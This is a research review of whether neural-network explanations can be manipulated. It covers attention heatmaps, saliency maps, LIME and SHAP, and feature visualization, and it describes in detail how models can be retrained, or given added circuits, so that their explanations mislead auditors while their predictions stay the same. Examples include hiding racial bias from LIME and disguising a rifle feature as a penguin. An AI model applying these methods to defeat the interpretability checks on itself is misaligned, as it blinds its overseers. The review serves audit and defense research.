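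In an example from the film sentences, most hidden states gave nearly the same prediction as the whole model. This is possible because the BiLSTM mixes information between words, so the hidden state at "was" may already reflect the word "waste". The heatmap shades "was" because that is the hidden state's position. Jain and Wallace found higher correlations for an encoder that handles each word separately, which fits this explanation.

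Tutek and Šnajder tried to make attention more informative by keeping the hidden states closer to their words. One method penalizes the squared distance between a hidden state and the vector for the word at the same position. On film reviews, shuffling the attention then lowered the F1 score by 43.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty. The penalty lowered the score before shuffling only slightly, from 88.3% to 87.1%. Another method also trained the model to fill in masked words. To get different attention, adversaries for this model mostly had to let their outputs differ more from the model's.

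Some researchers have doubts about the trained-adversary test itself. A model trained to copy another model's outputs, including its mistakes, may be pushed toward similar attention. A large difference in attention also doesn't show whether the alternative is sensible or misleading.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get different attention. This is only weak evidence that no such twins exist, because they used one training method, and the search on frozen networks had found alternatives on the same kinds of tasks. The training did work on the classification tasks. There, the adversaries' attention still ranked hidden states almost as well by mutual information with the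 output, which is how much a hidden state reveals about the prediction. Attention can therefore be a reasonable guide to the hidden states even when a heatmap over the words is misleading.

### Does a second heatmap refute the first?

Two pieces of evidence can each be enough for a conclusion, which weakens Jain and Wallace's argument that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative prediction. The two hidden states may even contain the same evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter put the objection as "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may offer one explanation but not the only one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, give the example of a film review with several favorable passages, where high attention on any one of them would be enough for a positive prediction.

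Whether the second heatmap refutes the first depends on what someone took the first to mean. The second heatmap refutes the claim that the network had to put a large weight on the hidden state at "waste" to reach its answer. It doesn't refute the claim that the network did put a large weight there, which is a fact about the calculation, or the claim that this hidden state was enough for the prediction. It also doesn't settle whether the word "waste" was necessary, because the network computed all the hidden states with the word present and the search then kept them fixed. Deleting the word from the text would test that more directly.

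The permutation test is stronger evidence against using attention heatmaps as explanations than the adversarial search is, because it samples ordinary rearrangements of the weights rather than finding one alternative among a vast number. If most rearrangements leave the output almost unchanged, the exact weights had little effect on that prediction, so a heatmap of them does little to explain it.

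An auditor usually wants to know whether the unshaded words in a heatmap were unimportant. Finding alternative weights for a frozen network doesn't answer that question. The manipulated models of Pruthi and colleagues used words on which they placed almost no attention, so an unshaded word isn't always unimportant. This doesn't mean that ordinary models conceal anything, but an auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can't rule out concealment from the heatmap. Attention weights describe one step in a mechanism, so they needn't satisfy implementation invariance, and reading them as a saliency map is a mistake.

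### Attention in transformers

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a head multiplies a value vector by an attention weight, and it then adds up the results. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that for long enough texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give exactly the same output.

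If each value vector has only one number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, equal weights give an output of 2. So do the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). These last two sets put weight on entirely different tokens, so the divergence between them is as large as possible even though the output is identical. When a text has n tokens and each value vector has d numbers, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

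This proof also treats the rest of the network as fixed. The model computes its attention weights from queries and keys, which may not produce all of these alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors as well as the length of the text.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In the three-token example, all three sets of weights become (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which still give an output of 2. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on a marker that separates sentences. The peak disappears in effective attention, so it did not affect the output.

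Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are hard to read as shares. Naim and Asher propose a variant that always sums to one, and in the example it gives equal weights in all three cases. The variant can still be negative, although they claim to prove otherwise. For the same three tokens, it turns the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Two sets of weights are guaranteed to give the same result under the variant only if the attention layer's outputs match, which is a stricter condition than equal predictions. Their experiments used the older type of model from the 2019 dispute.

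Transformers can also end up with very different attention patterns without an adversary. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this task with many attention patterns, including equal weights on everything. In practice, models with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't focus their attention on the last bracket still open, even though keeping track of that bracket is an obvious way to solve the task.

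Researchers still use attention to explain language models. *Robustness is Important* (2025) offers uneven attention as a "plausible explanation" for why a model's numerical predictions depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten language models questions such as whether the user believes a claim, right after the user had said they believed it. When the claim was false, each model's average attention to it was higher on the questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten. This correlation doesn't show whether the extra attention caused the errors.

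Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. This had no clear effect on GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on a fourth model roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". However, their largest model had only about three billion parameters, and they confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, while some of the null results were over longer ones. Because they raised attention in every head at once, their experiment also can't reveal whether particular heads matter.

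*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an active research question, but few would now treat a raw heatmap as sufficient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of all layers, after accounting for the information each token carries forward by itself. It uses only attention weights, so it would still miss a word whose small weight multiplies a long vector. Transformer relevance propagation also follows the other parts of the network, but it extends LRP, which can produce different scores for two models that always give the same outputs.

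How much this matters depends on who might want to mislead the tool. *AttnTrace* (2025) builds on average attention to find which passages in a prompt led to a model's answer, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. An attacker who can only write text can't retrain the model with a penalty on attention, but might still word the text to attract less of it. A developer who controls the training can use the penalty, so the same heatmap is weaker evidence in an audit of that developer's own model.

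## Can retraining change a saliency map and leave predictions alone?

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the available data. The functions f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100x₂ then agree on every data point. But the gradient of f is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (1, 100), so a gradient map shows x₁ as the only input that matters in f and x₂ as by far the more important one in g. Any other coefficient of x₂ would fit the data equally well, so someone who wants a particular map can pick the coefficient that produces it.

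The data in this example lie on a line in a plane. Researchers often assume that images similarly lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, since most arrangements of pixels look like noise. If two models agree everywhere on this surface, a small step along it must change both outputs by the same amount, so their gradients agree in those directions. Ordinary data don't constrain how the outputs change when a step leaves the surface. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a set of handwritten digits that lie exactly on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. A model's outputs on that surface fix its gradient in 10 directions at each image and leave the other 1,014 free.

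*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a theorem. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space. Then for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same output everywhere on the surface and whose map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, provided the entries of both maps are rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For the digits, d/D is about 0.01.

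The proof by Anders and colleagues works like the example with x₂. Near each data point, they choose coordinates in which the surface is flat, add a term like 100x₂ for every direction that leaves the surface, and blend these local pieces into one smooth function. They prove the result for the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that anyone can find it by training a network of ordinary size.

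Changing a simple model's saliency map while keeping its predictions doesn't require training. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 × income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that to the score. The weights change from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Every applicant gets the same decision, but gender now looks negligible next to the financial inputs.

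### Retrained networks

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that retraining can do this to large image classifiers. They started from three networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then finetuned each network with the loss

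L = L_C + λ L_F

where L_C is the usual classification loss and L_F, weighted by λ, is a penalty that shrinks as the saliency map approaches the one the manipulator wants.

Heo and colleagues applied the penalty to two kinds of map, LRP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the activations of a network's last convolutional layer, weights them by the gradient of a class score, and adds them up into a coarse heatmap. They also computed simple gradient maps, mainly to see whether these changed too.

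Heo and colleagues use the term "passive fooling" for making a map uninformative. One penalty moved the highlighted area to the frame of the image, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and a third pushed the map's center of mass away from its original position. Active fooling makes a map point to the wrong object. To do this, they combined photographs of elephants and firetrucks into single images and trained the network to swap the two maps, so that the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the firetruck. The table gives the share of test images on which the manipulation succeeded, judged by thresholds they chose themselves.

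| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM moved to the frame | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| LRP moved to the frame | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Grad-CAM for "elephant" swapped | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| LRP for "elephant" swapped | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Making the saliency map hide the evidence was therefore much easier than making it highlight a chosen wrong object, which hardly ever worked on DenseNet121. The original networks classified between 72.4% and 76.1% of the photographs correctly, and the manipulations lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Heo and colleagues don't report how often the original and manipulated networks agreed on individual images, so these pairs aren't shown to match as closely as the ones in the theorem.

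Manipulating one method's map affected other methods' maps unevenly. When they moved the LRP map to the frame, the simple gradient map also moved there on 67% to 88% of images, depending on the network. Moving the Grad-CAM map almost never moved the LRP map. An auditor who compares several methods might therefore notice the manipulation, unless the developer has trained the model to fool all of them. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) fooled several methods at once by including them all in one training penalty.

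Retraining might also have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM map they had manipulated. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map and measured how fast the prediction got worse. When the order came from the original map, predictions got worse at almost the same rate in the original and manipulated networks. When it came from the manipulated map, predictions in both networks got worse more slowly than when the order was random. The manipulated network was evidently still using the regions that its new map no longer highlighted.

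Anders and colleagues matched behavior more closely. Their loss penalized differences between the outputs of the original and retrained networks, and between the new map and a target in the shape of the number 42. They tested this on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The new maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared difference between the two networks' class probabilities was about 0.001.

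A single retrained network produced misleading maps under three methods: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, which guarantees equal maps only for networks that give the same output on every possible input. The method averages gradients along a line of inputs, most of which are not natural images, so networks that match only on natural images can differ there.

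Merging a second network into a text classifier can also change its saliency map while preserving almost all of its predictions. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "facade" network with almost the same output for every text but a very large gradient at the first word, then merged it with a BERT classifier. A nearly constant function can have a large gradient if it oscillates rapidly within a narrow range. For instance, 0.01 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 100. The merged model classified film reviews as positive or negative and agreed with the original 99% of the time. Ranked by gradient, the first word was the most important in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3% in the original model.

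Integrated gradients hardly changed in this test, from 2.2% to 2.8%. Its scores add up to the total change in output between the reference and the input, and ripples largely cancel in that sum. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%. The evidence on SmoothGrad, another averaging method, is also mixed. Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in VGG19's top-five accuracy (how often the right category is among the five best guesses) to fool it convincingly. The facade fooled it on 98.3% of sentences with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging makes some manipulations harder, but auditors can't rely on it to prevent them.

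The manipulation can also stay hidden until someone activates it. Fang and Choromanska trained networks whose maps looked normal on ordinary images and changed only when a trigger was present. For photographs of birds the trigger was a common photo filter, and for chest X-rays it was a moiré pattern, the faint lines that appear in photographs of screens. The networks largely kept their accuracy with and without the trigger, and four standard defenses against backdoors failed to stop the attack. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reported steering the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while preserving its predictions.

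### Projecting the map onto the data surface

The manipulation works through directions that leave the data surface, so Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that lies in those directions. At each data point, they split the gradient into a component along the surface and one perpendicular to it, and keep only the first. In the opening example, the surface is the x₁ axis, so (1, 0) stays as it is and (1, 100) becomes (1, 0). In the loan example, both sets of weights become approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender stands out again. Any two smooth models that agree exactly on the surface have identical projected gradients.

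This requires knowing where the surface is. For the digits and the clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image and its nearest neighbors in the training data. The CIFAR10 photographs were too far apart for that, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Small changes to those numbers alter the rebuilt image, and the directions in which it changes approximate the surface. The process took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and the researchers call doing the same for ImageNet "expensive and challenging".

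Faster hardware would shorten the computation, but Bordt and colleagues also found that the best generators of this type needed almost as many latent dimensions as an image has pixels. A surface with as many dimensions as the space around it includes every direction, so projecting onto it would remove nothing.

A developer who expects the auditor to project the saliency map could train against the projected map. Anders and colleagues tried this on the clothing images, and the projected maps changed far less than the ordinary ones had. In theory, projected maps should be identical for models that agree on the data, so the remaining change presumably comes from errors in estimating the surface and small differences in the models' outputs.

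Projection can also help when nobody has manipulated the model. Bordt and colleagues found that the component of a gradient along the surface has visible structure. For a handwritten 3, it gives negative scores to the places where extra strokes would make an 8. The other component looks like scattered spots. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, brought gradients closer to the surface on all of their datasets. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training tends to make maps sparser and steadier when the input is noisy, but finds that it can make them less stable relative to the model's output. Adversarial training also doesn't prevent deliberate manipulation. Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the frame.

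Projection gives no protection against one kind of manipulation. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Most saliency maps use the gradient of a single score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every score can change these gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities for any input.

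For example, suppose the scores for two classes are x₁ and 0. Subtracting x₁ from both gives 0 and −x₁. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the first score changes from (1, 0) to (0, 0). If the probabilities count as the output, the two models behave identically. Their gradients differ along the data surface, so projecting the gradients onto that surface doesn't remove the difference. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this trick to change a Grad-CAM heatmap that was supposed to locate a soccer ball.

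The fix here is simple, because maps computed from the probabilities, or from differences between scores, don't change. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) replaced the class score in Grad-CAM with its difference from the average of the other scores. On unmanipulated networks, the new maps were almost identical to the old ones. The researchers then finetuned four ImageNet networks to highlight the borders of images, much as Heo and colleagues had, and measured how far each map moved on 5,000 images. The mean squared change was smaller for the new maps than for Grad-CAM on DenseNet (0.05 vs. 0.10), ResNet (0.06 vs. 0.23) and Inception (0.04 vs. 0.25), and about the same on ConvNeXt.

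These results suggest that the finetuning worked partly by shifting all the scores together. They provide less evidence about an informed attacker, because Piland and colleagues did not report an attack trained against the new maps.

### Explaining a model by querying it

LIME and SHAP are popular partly because they need only black-box access to a model. To explain a decision about a person, they make many altered copies of that person's record, query the model on each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights become the importance scores. LIME makes its copies by adding random noise to the features, and SHAP by replacing a random subset of them with typical values from the data. Either method can produce records that no real person would have, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in prison.

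Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used these unnatural records to hide discrimination. They built a classifier with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

In their main example, f labels defendants as high or low risk by race alone, and ψ uses only an irrelevant feature that they added to the data. A third classifier, the detector, chooses between f and ψ. They trained it to tell real records from altered copies they had made. As a result, real defendants get the racist rule, f, and most of the queries from LIME or SHAP get the harmless rule, ψ.

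On records of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county, the version built to fool LIME made it rank the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and its decisions always matched those of f. The version built to fool SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of defendants and matched f for 91%. On data about crime in US communities and about German loan applicants, the versions built to fool SHAP matched f in only 75% and 80% of cases, respectively. The models that fool LIME therefore match f very closely on real data, but the ones that fool SHAP change many real decisions. This is probably because SHAP's copies keep some of the real values, so they are harder to tell from real records.

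How well the attack works depends on the detector's accuracy. LIME kept identifying the bias until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these curves on the Florida data and proposed multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores together. The product kept identifying the bias until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined slowly. But the paper didn't include an attack built against the product itself. Slack and colleagues had found that a model built to fool LIME doesn't fool SHAP, so a method can look robust if the attack was built for a different one.

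An auditor with real records could catch this particular model without LIME or SHAP by comparing its decisions for defendants of different races, because the bias is visible in its decisions about real people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a developer can make an unfair model look fair even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations computed afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that there are several ways to detect such manipulation, but none can rule it out in general.

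### Did the map fail, or the way people read it?

The functions f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100x₂ are on-data twins because x₂ is always 0 on ordinary data. The saliency map for g is its gradient, (1, 100), which correctly shows that g is very sensitive to x₂. If x₂ rose from 0 to 0.1, g would rise by 10 and f would not change. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that x₂ explains g's predictions on ordinary data, where it never varies.

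The same is true of the bank. Both versions of the model give gender a weight of 0.9, and changing an applicant from a woman to a man raises the score by 1.8 in either one. The mistake is to compare 0.9 with the 400.1 for income, which is the effect of raising an applicant's income by one unit while their taxes stay the same. For real applicants, one more unit of income brings 0.4 more units of taxes, so the score rises by only 400.1 − 400 = 0.1. An auditor who asked how changing only the applicant's gender would affect the decision would get the right answer from either version.

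This defense doesn't cover every manipulated map, because sometimes the method itself is a poor choice for the question. LRP can give exact twins different maps, so an LRP map can change when the function hasn't. The gradient of a single class score can change without affecting any probability. LIME's weights may fit the answers to its queries well, but people use them to explain how the model treats a particular real person, and for the models of Slack and colleagues that explanation is false.

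*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right way to compute SHAP values depends on what someone wants to know. SHAP has to fill in values for the features it removes. One version ignores the remaining features when it does this, which can create impossible records. Another uses values that are likely given the remaining features. This avoids impossible records but can assign importance to features the model never uses. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. The second version still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

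They then compared the two versions on practical tasks. For people refused a loan, the first version was better at identifying which features to change to lower the model's estimate of their risk. The second version was better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. They recommend the first version in most cases where the aim is to explain a model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

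Projection helps an overseer if the model will receive only ordinary inputs, because it removes irrelevant information about behavior off the data surface. If the model may receive unusual inputs, projection removes a useful warning, since the projected map of g doesn't show that a small change in x₂ would have a large effect. An overseer could compare the raw map with the projected one, but a large gap wouldn't prove manipulation, because ordinary training also leaves much of the gradient pointing off the surface.

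Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should not depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. Their method, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features alone predict the model's outputs on real data. It bases each prediction on the most similar real records. If a model decides by race alone, race predicts its outputs perfectly and an irrelevant feature doesn't, so an explanation that names the irrelevant feature gets a low score. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE always detected the kind of manipulation that Slack and colleagues introduced.

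But a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. If two features always have the same value in the data, AXE can't show which one the model uses. It also can't distinguish models that agree on all the data, because it depends only on their outputs there. For f and g, it would give a high score to an explanation that highlights x₁ and a low score to one that highlights x₂, even though the two models' predictions differ whenever x₂ isn't zero.

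## Can a network be altered so that pictures of its features mislead?

Unlike a saliency map, which explains a network's response to one input, feature visualization is a way to picture what part of a network responds to in general. A researcher picks a unit, either a single neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image), and starts from an image of random noise. Software computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats this hundreds of times. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers.

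Without further constraints, the search tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns that people can't interpret. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedies. The software adjusts the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image before each step, which favors patterns that survive such changes.

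The pictures still look very different from natural images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized picture raised a model's predicted response in a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same kind of search to make adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause mistakes. A developer can therefore try the approach that worked on saliency maps, which is to change the network's behavior only on inputs that don't resemble natural images.

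### Separate paths for photographs and synthetic pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding a small circuit, a set of connected units with a particular function, to an ImageNet classifier called Inception-V1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A new classifier, E, outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic picture. Three more units combine these signals:

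B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. If k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8, then for a photograph B is ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C is ReLU(8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. For a synthetic picture, B is 3 and C is ReLU(8 − 100) = 0, so A behaves like the donut unit. A search that starts from noise passes only through synthetic pictures, so a visualization of A shows a donut, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

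E has an easy task. Geirhos and colleagues trained it to tell photographs from images produced during the search, using about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer its own copy of the circuit, so that the visualization for each class showed another class's picture. This lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 69.146% to 68.744%, which they attribute to E's occasional mistakes. They could also replace D with a unit that had any chosen image stored in its weights. When they stored the *Mona Lisa*, the visualization showed a distorted version of it.

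The altered network is an on-data twin of the original. The two networks made the same prediction for 99.52% of 10,000 photographs from a newer ImageNet test set, and for 98.62% of 5,878 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a network with exactly the desired behavior exists whenever natural images and the images produced during the search do not overlap.

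Their second method doesn't need a classifier, because visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. In a simplified version, x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly two unrelated patterns are present, and a unit computes ReLU(x₁). The developer adds ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂ − b) to the unit's output, with b large enough that the new term is zero for every natural image. The search raises x₁ until the new term becomes positive. After that, increasing x₂ by one raises the output by 10, while increasing x₁ by one raises it by only 2, so the second pattern comes to dominate the picture.

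Using these silent units, Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't change, and neither did any prediction on the two additional sets of photographs. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Photographs and visualizations activated that network's units to more similar degrees, so the added units had to respond to some photographs, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

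### Changing the picture by finetuning

Bareeva and colleagues point out that an auditor could notice the added parts by inspecting the network's architecture. Their method, Gradient Slingshots, only finetunes the existing weights. They pick a target image and train the unit so that, in the region between the starting noise and the target, its activation falls in proportion to the squared distance from the target. The gradient then points straight at the target, and each step of the search removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 10%, less than 1% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Another term in the training loss keeps the activations on ordinary images close to their original values.

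Researchers altered a ResNet-50 so that the picture for its "wolf spider" unit looked something like a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The picture had the dog's eyes and fur and the ball's green from the target photograph, but not the photograph's layout. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. In smaller networks, the pictures were near-perfect copies of the target.

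They also staged an audit of a CLIP-based weapon detector that they had trained to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualized the detector's internal features would find one whose picture showed a rifle, and could then discover that this feature pushed the decision toward "no weapon". After about five minutes of finetuning, the feature's picture showed a penguin instead. The feature still identified rifles perfectly, and the detector still labeled all of them harmless. The share of other weapons the detector caught fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

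### From single units to circuits

Researchers also use feature visualization to interpret existing circuits in a network. They choose a unit, called the head, look for the earlier channels that drive it, and visualize each one. One automated method scores every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another, by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the head's activation with respect to that weight and averaging the absolute values. It then keeps the kernels with the highest scores.

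In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) first tried ProxPulse, an attack on pictures alone. They finetuned networks so that every unit in a layer became highly active on all images close to a chosen target. This changed both the synthetic pictures and the photographs that activated each unit most. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The attack left circuits mostly intact. In one example, at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer stayed the same, and pruning the circuit to 30% of its parameters restored the circuit head's original picture.

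They therefore designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, whose loss has three parts. The first penalizes changes in the network's outputs. The second keeps the head highly active around its original visualization, so that its picture stays the same. The third compares pairs of kernels and adds a penalty whenever a kernel that originally ranked near the top still scores higher than one that didn't.

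The attack targeted ten heads in each of three AlexNet layers, one at a time. Accuracy and the heads' own pictures stayed about the same. Circuits extracted from the attacked networks reproduced the heads' responses to training images about as well as the original circuits had. But outside the head's own layer, the new kernel rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones, and the pictures along the circuit changed too. For one head that had seemed to detect round objects with a vertical axis, the new circuit shared few channels with the old one but still looked like a plausible explanation. Attacks on several circuits at once were less successful when they also had to preserve accuracy.

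The new circuits may describe the altered network correctly, because finetuning changed the weights and the head may now get its response from different channels. The penguin picture, in contrast, was misleading, because Bareeva and colleagues showed that the feature still detected rifles. The circuits in this test kept 60% of the parameters, which could include both old and new routes to the same response, but the diagrams show only the top four channels in each layer. Removing each set of channels in turn and measuring the effect on the head would help show which channels produce its response. Even without tampering, a network can have several circuits that each seem to explain the same behavior.

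### Do the pictures work on unaltered networks?

Researchers who study a network they trained themselves have no reason to fear that someone tampered with it. Geirhos and colleagues grant that most developers have good intentions, but they don't think a tool's reliability should depend on that. This is a good answer for an outside auditor, whose job is partly to check the developer. It matters less to researchers studying their own network, for whom a test on an unaltered Inception-V1 is more relevant.

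The test checks whether a visualization for a class, such as cats, activates roughly the same units as photographs of that class. Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and computed rank correlations between activations in every layer. They rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

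Ordinary differences between datasets don't explain the result. Photographs of the same class from the two additional sets still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their evidence comes from one network, one visualization method and the units of one layer, which is too little to support so strong a conclusion. A picture can also take an unusual route through the early layers and still show a pattern that the unit responds to in photographs. They also describe an experiment in which people used visualizations to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. People did better than chance, although example photographs helped them more. The pictures therefore carry some information about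 unaltered networks, but a researcher needs other evidence before relying on a picture.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is right either. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might detect only grass while its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, and that picture would pass the test.

Even when nobody has altered the network, a picture of a feature can fail because the unit responds to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. The image that activates the unit most strongly leaves those snouts out. The paper proposes also searching for the image that lowers the activation most, which would show them.

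### What the strongest activation leaves open

Even a perfect search would find only an input that gives the unit its highest or lowest activation. Suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1. In one network, its activation rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as the input goes from 0 to 0.1, then from 0.9 to 1 over the rest of the range. In another, it rises steadily from 0 to 0.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then from 0.1 to 1 over the rest. Both activations are lowest at an input of 0 and highest at an input of 1, so the two units have identical visualizations. But at an input of 0.5, the first unit's activation is about 0.94 and the second's is about 0.06.

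Geirhos and colleagues prove a general limit on how well someone can predict a unit's activation from its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the activation on other inputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two values. Nor can any method guarantee to tell which of the two an activation is closer to. Knowing that the activation only ever rises as the inputs increase doesn't help. Exact prediction is possible if the activation is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. If the activation changes slowly enough from one input to another, one can at least tell which extreme it is closer to.

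These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often trained networks contain such misleading units. They are compatible with the human experiment, in which people's predictions were better than chance. But someone who sees only a unit's picture can't tell whether such predictions work for that unit.

### Checking or replacing the pictures

The simplest check is to look at the photographs that activate a unit most. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on their own altered networks. About 91 of the 100 test images that most activated the rifle feature before finetuning were still in the top 100 afterward, and none of the new ones showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 stayed the same, although the top image was now of a Dalmatian. An auditor who saw rifles in the photographs and a penguin in the visualization would know that something was wrong.

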